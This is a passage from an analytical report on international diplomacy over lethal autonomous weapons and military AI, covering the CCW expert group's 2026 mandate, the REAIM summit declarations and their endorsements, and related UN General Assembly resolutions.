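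Supporters of a treaty hoped for a mandate to negotiate one at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but the parties renewed the expert group instead. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists two one-week sessions for the following year. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the countries that have most notably used the consensus rule to block negotiations.

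In 2023 fourteen states, most of them Latin American, submitted a complete draft "Protocol VI" on autonomous weapons to the Group of Governmental Experts (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). That November the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This was the first mandate to name an instrument as the object of the group's work. The last four words allowed governments that wanted a treaty and those that wanted guidelines to accept the same sentence. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called it a "carefully crafted formula" in a speech (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

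The United States supported some rules at this point. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes draft articles on "prohibitions and other regulatory measures" from ten states, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. According to their title, the measures rest on international humanitarian law, the existing law of armed conflict. Such prohibitions spell out what the law already forbids, while many treaty supporters also want to ban weapons that it arguably allows.

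The group spent much of its time on the definition. The word "lethal" had been in dispute for a decade, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States were among those that wanted to keep it. If the word stays, a government can argue that a system it built to destroy radars or to injure people falls outside the rules. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, still included a warning that no part of it had reached consensus until all of it had.

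Even so, Brazil and other states (2025) declared in a working paper that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said the same, 66 of them parties to the convention. That is just over half the parties, far short of consensus.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the last day of its final session, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's later remarks to the preparatory committee. The agreed elements describe a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and can cause death. The description excludes cases in which the person who plans or carries out the attack chooses the specific target and the time. It would therefore cover a drone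 that searches an area for tanks and attacks those it finds, but not a missile that homes in on a ship chosen by the crew that fires it.

The elements also set out what states should do to respect existing law. States should keep the weapons under responsible human command, place suitable limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much. These measures are far more concrete than the 2019 principles. But each army would judge for itself which limits are suitable and what is feasible, so an outsider could seldom tell whether it had complied.

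The ICRC was not satisfied either. In a paper for the review conference, 日本時事新聞 reports, it objected that the group had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but was missing from the final text. The proposed ban on weapons that target people was also unresolved. Earlier in the year, according to WILPF, Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs.

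### The Seventh Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Hardly any government wanted the expert group to stop, but governments disagreed about what it should write and how fast. The table compares the main proposals with the decision, using figures 日本時事新聞 took from the conference documents.

| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
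|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, as committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision of the conference | An instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven countries were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that governments should settle the remaining questions during negotiations, not in another round of discussion. But in a working paper of 4 November, the United States maintained that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, if used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. It also pointed out that states can update a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it at once, without waiting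 for ratification. That is a fair practical point about software, but it is not a reason for the first version to take until the end of 2029.

Russia had also made clear that it preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines, according to Løvold. Israel also opposed binding rules. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article that relays Reuters, lists Israel with Russia and the United States among the military powers that opposed the proposed approach.

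The size of the other camp depends on what one counts. Reuters put the number of countries that wanted binding rules fairly soon at around 100. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference, according to Anews. On 29 October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament in New York, voted for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained.

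The ICRC accurately cited the 163 votes as a call to negotiate. But the word "instrument" covers guidelines as well as treaties, so some governments that oppose a treaty probably voted for the resolution. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of reporting by *The Guardian*, names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also describes European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or being open to one, so the position of the large European countries is unclear. About 100 is the safer figure for support for binding rules.

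The conference instead spent much of its time debating when observers could speak. The European Union had attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and in recent years had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. In the week before the conference, two annual meetings on existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas. Russia had insisted that observers speak only in one segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and that the whole segment stop if any party complained of a breach. Løvold reports that Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and that the United States, Britain and Panama also objected.

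The parties' annual meeting in 2025 had already been cut short for procedural reasons. Its president had accepted the post on the understanding that the format would be short, and the meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of the review conference, and the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, sent delegations into informal consultations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported that campaigners suspected Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they did not formally review the convention.

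Much of the work took place behind closed doors. A dispute over when observers could speak had ended with many of them excluded from the room. Stop Killer Robots complained that it and other observers could not attend many of the discussions. States outside the convention had the same problem, and on the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the president in protest.

The parties reached a decision shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. By then, they disagreed only over a verb. Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept "negotiate", and the parties settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

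Under the final document, the expert group will write an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. Its report must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The parties also formally endorsed the September elements, so the group does not have to start again.

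### Achievement or postponement

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Thöni, who was more pleased, told reporters that the parties had agreed to start work on an instrument after more than ten years of discussion, and that diplomacy could still deliver results at a time of deep division. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), some of the negotiators who had been up all night said only that the result was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function.

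Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, was quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. He saw only a decision to keep talking "for the 14th year". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but thought the large majority in favour of negotiations had sent a strong signal.

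The new mandate is a step forward from the 2023 one, which gave the group three years to agree on the elements of an instrument. The group now has two years to write the instrument itself. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports Nakamitsu's argument that this will take intensive negotiations whatever the mandate calls them. She is probably right, in which case the choice of verb matters less than the dispute suggested. The more serious weakness is that the group must also adopt its 2028 report by consensus, so a state that would not accept "negotiate" in 2026 can refuse to recommend a binding protocol two years later.

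Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as a "meaningless waste of resources". Little money would be wasted, since ten days of meetings cost an estimated $348,700. The lost time matters more, though how much depends on what governments do while the talks continue.

Critics of dialogue predict that the countries with most to gain from delay will favour long discussions and resist deadlines, and states' behaviour in the talks gives this some support. The United States, a leading developer of these weapons, asked for five more years to produce a non-binding document. Russia fits the prediction less well, because it obstructed the discussions too. Supporters of dialogue can reply that the texts have become more specific, from general principles in 2019 to practical precautions in 2026, and that Russia and the United States blocked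 none of them.

There is much less evidence that the talks changed national policy. The best-known national rule on these weapons is a Pentagon directive from 2012, two years before the talks began. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, but the 2012 version already contained this requirement.

The talks may have influenced Japan's position. In 2024 Japan told the UN that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that work without any human involvement. It added that responsibility cannot pass to machines, an idea found in both the 2019 principles and the 2026 elements. This overlap counts as some shared understanding on the five-step scale, although Japan might have held the same view without the talks. The statement about its intentions is weaker evidence that the talks had an effect, because a country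 gives up little by renouncing a weapon it had no plans to build.

Meanwhile, armed forces have kept adding autonomy to their weapons. Activists cited by the Los Angeles Times say drones able to choose and strike targets on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not on a large scale. Reuters reported concern about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. A week before the conference, North Korea boasted of a new AI-enabled torpedo system.

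Israel and the United States have used AI-based targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3. These systems help people find and choose targets. If a person then decides on the target and the time, the attack falls outside the description that the expert group agreed in September, even if that person had only seconds to think. Even a strict protocol on autonomous weapons might therefore not cover the most widespread military use of AI against human targets.

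There is no well-documented case of an army giving up or holding back an autonomous weapon because of the Geneva talks. The talks may still have influenced what armies do, since nobody knows what they would have built otherwise. The talks have reached an agreed text, but there are few signs so far of adopted policy or changed conduct. The critics are closer to the truth about the weapons themselves, though Nakamitsu's description is a fair account of the diplomacy.

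### Leaving the consensus forum

Governments that could not get a ban through the CCW have twice gone elsewhere. In 1996 the parties tightened the convention's protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to write their own ban, which they signed in December 1997. Norway led a similar process that produced a treaty banning cluster munitions in 2008. No single state could veto either text. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty.

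Grete Herlofson, the Secretary-General of the Norwegian Red Cross, had these treaties in mind when she urged Norway and other countries, just before the review conference, to prepare a "parallel process". She told a Norwegian radio programme that she would be very surprised if Russia and the United States accepted any legal restrictions in the CCW.

Both treaties have come under strain. A paper for the 2026 review conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) claims that the global norm has grown stronger, but acknowledges that fewer states are joining, that one has withdrawn and that use, transfer and production continue. Lithuania, the state that withdrew, has also left the mine ban treaty, as have Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland, all of which cited the threat from Russia. Autonomous weapons are also likely to appeal most to states that feel threatened, so a treaty on them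 could lose members in the same way.

Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise than anti-personnel mines. A deminer can recognise a mine, and photographs of its victims need little explanation. Autonomy depends largely on software, so investigators can seldom tell from a drone strike whether a person chose the target. The mine ban relied heavily on campaigners who could document violations by countries inside and outside the treaty. Campaigners against autonomous weapons would often lack such proof.

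Governments' most common objection is that the countries that matter would stay out of a treaty. Japan's government has argued that rules on autonomous weapons will work only if all the states concerned take part, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 agrees, arguing that a treaty without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would bind Japan but not its neighbours.

This is a strong argument against expecting too much from a separate treaty, but a weaker one for staying in the CCW. CCW protocols bind only the states that join them, so the United States could let one pass and then decline to ratify it. Yet the United States and Russia still resist a binding text, which suggests they expect it to constrain them even if they never sign, perhaps through pressure from allies or a gradual change in what other armies consider acceptable. If so, a treaty written outside the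 CCW might have some of the same effect.

The UN General Assembly offers another route, since it decides by majority vote. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution led to a two-day meeting in New York in May 2025. Officials from 96 countries attended, according to Human Rights Watch, and at least two dozen of them were from countries that had never joined the CCW. The meeting covered human rights and police use of such weapons, which the Geneva talks mostly leave aside to focus on the law of armed conflict. Before the review conference, Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly as a possible place for negotiations if consensus failed.

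However, the October 2026 vote does not settle the matter. The 163 states asked for negotiations within the CCW, and some of them might not support a move to another forum. Support had also stopped growing. Three fewer states voted in favour than in December 2024 and two more voted against, and the new opponents included the United States.

Moving the talks to another forum need not waste the work done in Geneva. Russia and the United States did not block the September elements, so a group of willing states could start from them and add the prohibitions that the expert group left out. The Arms Trade Treaty has a similar history. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on its text in March 2013, and the General Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later.

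The new mandate may make governments reluctant to try this soon. The expert group meets again from 1 to 5 March 2027. A foreign ministry that does not want to quarrel with Washington can reasonably say it is waiting for the group's recommendation in 2028. If the group fails to agree on one, the next review conference is not due until 2031.

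## Military AI: the REAIM summits and the UN exchanges that followed

The Geneva talks deal only with autonomous weapons. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also cover other military uses of AI, including intelligence, logistics and drawing up lists of possible targets for a person to approve. Their outcome documents have become more specific since 2023, but the latest has fewer endorsements than either of the previous two. Most of the evidence that the summits changed any army's rules comes from unnamed governments describing their own progress.

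### From a Dutch motion to a series of summits

In 2021 a parliamentary motion urged the Dutch government to pursue a treaty on autonomous weapons, and this led to the first summit, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The government responded with something broader and less binding, a two-day conference on military AI in general, which its foreign and defence ministries held in The Hague in February 2023 with South Korea as co-host. The Call to Action that REAIM (2023) issued at the end does not mention autonomous weapons.

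Critics of dialogue could cite this as a case of talk replacing a commitment, but the Netherlands also kept working on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and the summits do not seem to have detracted from that effort.

The hosts also had their own reasons for holding the summits. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), said, "If we leave AI to others, we are leaving our future to others." Neither the Netherlands nor South Korea can set the terms of military AI alone, but both can invite others to discuss them. Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, says that middle powers lead and sustain the series.

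The Call to Action justifies inviting companies and researchers on the grounds that most AI development takes place in the civil sector. Many armies will therefore depend on companies' design choices. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports that most states at UNIDIR's regional consultations before the third summit expected to buy their systems abroad and especially valued the chance to talk to industry.

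Attendance has been broad, with gaps. Russia was not invited to the first summit, in The Hague, and Ukraine did not attend, according to the technology site TechSpot. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, drew government representatives from 96 countries, according to Lee's Reuters report *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*. The third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, drew 85 countries. Between summits, the organisers held ten regional consultations, including in Nairobi, Santiago and Islamabad. Some governments still told Afina that they did not understand how the hosts chose whom to invite.

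Companies and campaigners can speak at the summits, but the official lists of endorsers name only states. The 2023 text invited "all stakeholders worldwide" to join. The Blueprint for Action, issued in Seoul (REAIM, 2024), instead invited states to "join" and everyone else to "support and associate with" it. Pathways to Action, the text from A Coruña (REAIM, 2026), defines REAIM as "a State-led, multistakeholder initiative".

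Reserving endorsement for states makes sense for many of the clauses, since only a government can order a legal review of a weapon or set rules for its troops. But it means the companies that build the systems make no commitments. The 2026 text merely invites states to raise awareness of the summit principles among their national industries.

### Three texts compared

| Subject | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
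|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Appropriate safeguards and human oversight" | "Appropriate human involvement", with measures on human judgement and control over the use of force | Decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it; the right degree of involvement depends on context, function, training and fatigue |
| Responsibility | Humans remain responsible and accountable | The same, and responsibility can never pass to machines | States and individuals answer for actions and omissions; clear chains of command; audit trails |
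| Legal review | No clause | Encouragement to develop effective review procedures | Conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare |
| Testing | Warning against adoption without enough testing; exchange of lessons | Further discussion of measures such as rigorous testing protocols | Testing requirements in policy, doctrine and procurement; certification where appropriate; a link between each system and the uses it was tested for |
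| Nuclear weapons | No clause | Human control over all actions critical to decisions on their use | No clause |
| Follow-up | More dialogue; national frameworks and strategies | More global and regional dialogue; national strategies and legislation | National focal points; voluntary confidence-building; closer links with industry at future summits |

The clauses on testing show the clearest progress. In 2023 governments agreed only that adopting AI without sufficient testing could cause harm. Under the 2026 text, a procurement official would, roughly, put test requirements in the contract and record the uses for which the system passed. For example, a targeting tool that worked in the desert would need new tests before an army used it in a city.

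The clauses on legal review also became firmer. Before an army uses a new weapon, a legal review checks whether the law of armed conflict would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires this of states that have joined the protocol. For them, the 2026 clause repeats an existing duty, so it is shallow by the standard of Downs and his co-authors. It could matter more to a state that hasn't joined, or to one that joined but never set up a review procedure.

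The record on human control is mixed. The 2026 text's list of factors, including whether the operator is tired, is more useful to a commander than the word "appropriate" alone. But the 2026 text omits the Seoul phrase about human judgement and control "over the use of force", and its new clause begins with systems that advise people. Before the 2026 summit, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs credited the Seoul text with ensuring "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners for a treaty prefer. Neither text contains that phrase.

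The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2025) had identified human control over nuclear weapons, legal review and data governance as three points in the Seoul text that were important for future norms. Just over a year later, the A Coruña text strengthened the point on legal review, narrowed the one on data governance to protecting data against theft and tampering, and dropped the point on human control over nuclear weapons.

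The texts have grown more detailed but contain few commitments that an outsider could check. The 2026 recommendations all follow the words "we invite all stakeholders, as applicable", so even "conduct legal reviews" is only an invitation. Qualifiers such as "consider", "where appropriate" and "consistent with national security" weaken the 2026 text further. The 2023 text was vaguer, but its endorsers wrote that "we will work to ensure" human responsibility. The clause on a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer, is probably the easiest to check, because a government either names one or does not. None of the three texts sets a deadline, requires states to report or provides for a review of what they have done.

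The texts also leave unresolved what "responsible" military AI requires. After three years of meetings, governments agreed on many of the risks but still disagreed on this point. Afina recounts that at the 2025 consultations, some states wanted "responsible AI" to mean preventing the technology from making weapons more lethal, while others saw adopting military AI as the responsible course, as long as they stayed within the law. The 2023 text had accommodated both views by warning that slow adoption could bring military disadvantage and that hasty adoption could cause harm.

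### Who endorsed the texts

| Summit | Countries represented | Endorsements | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Over 60 | 57 in a count of March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | More than 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day; 40 by 26 February; 45 by early July | No | No |

Published counts of endorsements from the first summit differ. Hoekstra announced "more than 60" at its close, but GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counted 57 states a month later, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. That figure is consistent with both the "more than 50" in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) and Harjani's "nearly 60".

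The number of endorsements for the third summit's declaration depends on when they were counted. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, gives 35 on the closing day. Three weeks later, RSIS counted 40. The official list, in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had grown to 45 by early July. Comparing the closing-day figure with the final totals of earlier summits therefore exaggerates the fall in endorsements, although there was still a fall.

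About two thirds of the 45 are European. The list includes three nuclear powers (Britain, France and Pakistan) and one country fighting a major war, Ukraine. India, Israel and Russia are missing.

### Why support fell

Several attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the dispute over Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. These tensions may explain some of the absences, but Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea endorsed a text that the United States had rejected. Poland and the three Baltic states did not, perhaps because they were reluctant to go against the United States, or to accept limits while Russia accepted none. Finland and Norway, however, also border Russia and endorsed it.

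The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the second motive to Reuters as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. The comparison fits a binding treaty better than this document, because a state could endorse Pathways to Action and give up almost nothing. It applies here only if governments expected the wording to lead to firmer commitments later. Some did worry about that. Afina found that some states wanted formal talks kept inside the UN partly because discussions elsewhere could influence their international commitments.

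Greater detail may also have put governments off. Afina, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. But the Seoul text was also more concrete than its predecessor, as Brekelmans stressed in NDTV's *South Korea Summit Announces 'Blueprint' For Using AI In The Military*, and the total number of endorsements did not fall. The share of attendees endorsing the text did fall. Nearly everyone who came to The Hague signed, while roughly 30 governments at Seoul did not, according to the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute. So support was already becoming less general before transatlantic relations worsened.

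Carnegie Council saw the Seoul refusals as a sign that democracies and authoritarian states understand "responsible AI" differently, but warned against reading them as a lack of concern. The regional consultations suggest more ordinary reasons as well. Several governments felt unable to endorse an international position on military AI because they had no national one. Others wanted more attention to the gap between rich and poor countries' access to AI.

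Some Latin American states objected to the nuclear clause in the Seoul text. Their region has banned nuclear weapons from its territory, and they feared that rules for controlling these weapons would make them seem legitimate. The A Coruña text omitted the clause, yet by July only Chile, Ecuador and Panama had endorsed it from Latin America, so the clause can't have been the only obstacle.

RSIS also blames the delay of the third summit, which the organisers had planned for the second half of 2025. Some momentum was gone by the time it took place. RSIS rejects the explanation that the UN had become a rival forum, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions. Their sponsorship is evidence of their own intentions, but other governments could still treat the forums as alternatives. States with few diplomats told Afina that they put the UN first.

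China and the United States need separate explanations. In 2023 China endorsed the Call to Action but recommended working through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Its later absences fit that preference but do not prove it. The United States endorsed two texts under President Biden, then turned away from both the summits and the UN process under President Trump. The change of policy in Washington explains this better than the wording of the A Coruña text does. For the smaller states that dropped out or stayed away, nobody has published evidence good enough to choose between the explanations.

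### Proposals for something permanent

At the 2023 summit the Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, with members from several professions and sectors and two years to make recommendations. Its report, *Responsible by Design*, appeared in September 2025. RSIS summarises its five core recommendations:

1. Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law.
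2. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.
3. Conclude a legally binding agreement to keep decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons under human control.
4. Establish a permanent dialogue mechanism.
5. Create a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help countries build capacity.

Pathways to Action includes the first two, which resemble what governments had already endorsed in Seoul. It omits the other three, which would have required a treaty, a standing body and a staff.

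RSIS finds none of these omissions surprising. Nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals, and most governments are wary of paying for new institutions. The missing dialogue mechanism is still awkward for supporters of dialogue, because the summits' own commission had recommended a permanent dialogue and the participating states left even that out of a non-binding text. Three weeks after the A Coruña summit, it was unclear whether a fourth would take place.

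The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank that served as the commission's secretariat, was more positive. It presented the reference to the report in Pathways to Action as a direct contribution to policy (HCSS, 2026). The reference is one paragraph in which governments "take note" of the report, a phrase that in diplomatic usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

At the first REAIM summit, the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which only states could endorse. The endorsing states held one plenary meeting in 2024 and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight, a step REAIM has never taken. But Harjani reports that all efforts to advance the declaration paused when the American administration changed in early 2025. The working groups depended on one government's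 interest more than REAIM does, since its summits have already had several hosts.

On 19 June 2026 Kenya announced that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi. The Ministry of Defence's *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026) gave the dates as 7–8 April 2027, but by October they had moved to 14–15 April, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026). Organisers want the meeting to focus on implementation, including national capabilities and the readiness of institutions.

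Harjani thinks that Kenya should not make another outcome document its main aim. He suggests working groups to write guidelines on specific issues, a permanent platform for talks with companies, and larger regional consultations that would train officials. Guidelines on, say, testing a targeting system would be more useful than a fourth set of principles. But if the summits stopped issuing texts, outsiders would lose one of the few ways to see whether governments are moving closer to agreement. Publishing each guideline with a list of the states that use it would avoid that problem.

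### The move to the General Assembly

Soon after the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea led General Assembly resolution 79/239, which passed in December 2024 with what Harjani calls overwhelming support. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others on military AI. The resulting report was the first by a Secretary-General on the subject, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

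A second resolution, 80/58, arranged a meeting to discuss that report. The First Committee passed it on 6 November 2025 by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The United States and Russia voted against it (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), although the United States had endorsed the Seoul text fourteen months earlier.

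The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 167 votes to 5, again with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China neither voted against the resolution nor abstained.

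Almost four times as many states thus voted for UN resolution 80/58 as endorsed Pathways to Action, but they were agreeing to less. States that voted for the resolution agreed to a three-day meeting and a written summary, while those that endorsed the summit text accepted recommendations on testing, legal review and chains of command. The UN process involved nearly every state but had hardly any agreed content, while the summits produced more substantive agreement among far fewer states.

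The UN meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 was the first on military AI in general, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The United States did not attend. Experts described how armies use AI to find targets and recommend courses of action to commanders. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and make unintended escalation more likely.

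Proposals included a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants reached no consensus on measures but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. Critics of dialogue would expect that result, but a first meeting with no mandate to negotiate could hardly have produced much else.

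Civil society groups could speak at the UN meeting. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) includes statements the group delivered in three sessions. The group called for a moratorium on AI systems for the use of force, including those that only advise commanders, until international rules and effective safeguards exist. It also wanted companies to stop supplying such systems until then. None of the three REAIM texts contains such a demand, so the UN meeting included a wider range of views than the summit documents reflect.

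Resolution 80/58 required a factual summary of the exchanges for the First Committee that autumn, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the months before then to think about next steps. When the committee met in October, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. Pakistan warned that armies already use AI to identify targets. The United States did not consider the UN the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, and some supporters of international rules looked ahead to Nairobi instead.

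The committee's autumn resolution on autonomous weapons belongs to the Geneva process. It is unclear whether the committee also voted on a successor to resolution 80/58.

### What governments did differently

The best evidence that the summits influenced national policy comes from the regional consultations of 2025. Participants told Afina that both earlier outcome documents had informed work on national strategies, and that REAIM discussions had contributed to legal reviews of weapons. In Africa, governments wrote or began many of their strategies in 2024 and 2025, and participants there credited the 2024 consultations with prompting them. One state had created a unit in its armed forces to check that military AI complies with humanitarian law, though not necessarily because of REAIM.

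If these accounts are accurate, REAIM has reached the fourth step of the scale, adopted policy. But the governments are anonymous, so nobody can compare their claims with their laws or directives. They were also speaking at events that the summits' organisers had convened, and may have wanted to please their hosts. South Korea and Spain, which hosted the second and third summits, paid for the study, and UNIDIR had facilitated the consultations that the study assesses. The findings may still be accurate, and Afina also reports plenty of criticism, but they need independent confirmation.

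Having a national policy may also make a government more likely to endorse the summit texts. Some governments told Afina that their policy had made endorsement easier, while others gave the lack of one as a reason for not endorsing. A list of endorsers with national policies would therefore be weak evidence that endorsement led to those policies, because many endorsers may have had the policy first.

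States that did not endorse Pathways to Action, the latest REAIM text, are writing AI strategies too. Afina names eight countries whose national AI strategies came up during the consultations, some of them general strategies that could also apply to the military. Of the eight, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines endorsed the text, while Azerbaijan, Egypt, India, Kazakhstan and Vietnam did not. Some of these five may still have learned from the consultations, which are open to states that have endorsed none of the texts. But governments everywhere were writing AI strategies in these years, and many would have done so without REAIM.

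Two regional initiatives offer slightly firmer clues. In October 2024, a month after Seoul, the defence ministers of the Americas held a meeting in Argentina that included a working group on the "responsible development, application and governance" of AI in the military domain. Early in 2025, the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations issued a joint statement on AI in defence. The first group's title closely resembles the language of the summits, so the vocabulary may have spread from REAIM, which would count as shared understanding. However, a month is a short time to organise a working group, and Argentina later abstained on resolution 80/58.

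Better evidence would be a procurement rule or legal review procedure that cites a summit text, or a draft of one that changed after a summit. Afina's account of REAIM's influence includes neither. The claim that the summits changed national policy is plausible but unconfirmed until governments publish such documents.

There is even less evidence of an effect on military conduct. The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts, which include clauses on human oversight and involvement. According to Klare, its forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. This does not show that the United States violated either text, because a person may have examined every target and neither text defines how much examination is enough. But the texts do little to restrain an army if it can expand its use of AI targeting this far without clearly departing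 from them.

Ukraine is a similar case. It had introduced AI-enabled drones by the time of the Seoul summit, and it endorsed the 2026 text while still at war. No clause in that text clearly requires it to withdraw a weapon. There is no well-documented case of any endorsing state delaying, changing or giving up a military AI system because of REAIM. Secrecy could hide such a case, but the organisers would have good reason to publicise it.

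Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, asks whether such agreements can have any effect when the most powerful countries openly sideline them. They probably can't affect the American and Chinese armed forces, at least for now. The summits could still affect the countries that buy military AI, which include most of those at the consultations. In an exercise there, officials worked through an imaginary purchase and discussed what they would require from a supplier, such as information about training data and an interface that shows the expected harm to civilians. If Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the other endorsers put the 2026 testing requirements into their contracts, companies would have a commercial reason to meet them, regardless of what Washington or Beijing had endorsed. So far there is no well-documented case of a defence ministry rejecting a product on those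 grounds.

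## Forums that only discuss: the UNIDIR roundtable and the UN Global Dialogue

Endorsing a REAIM text is easy for a government, but outsiders can see whether it has done so. Two other forums have not asked governments for even that much. The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) is a small group of specialists, while the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew thousands of people to Geneva in July 2026. If talking reduces risk by itself, the effects should be visible in these forums, but so far they are faint. Both have brought rivals together, but nobody has convincingly traced a change in any government's policy to either of them.

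### Inside the roundtable

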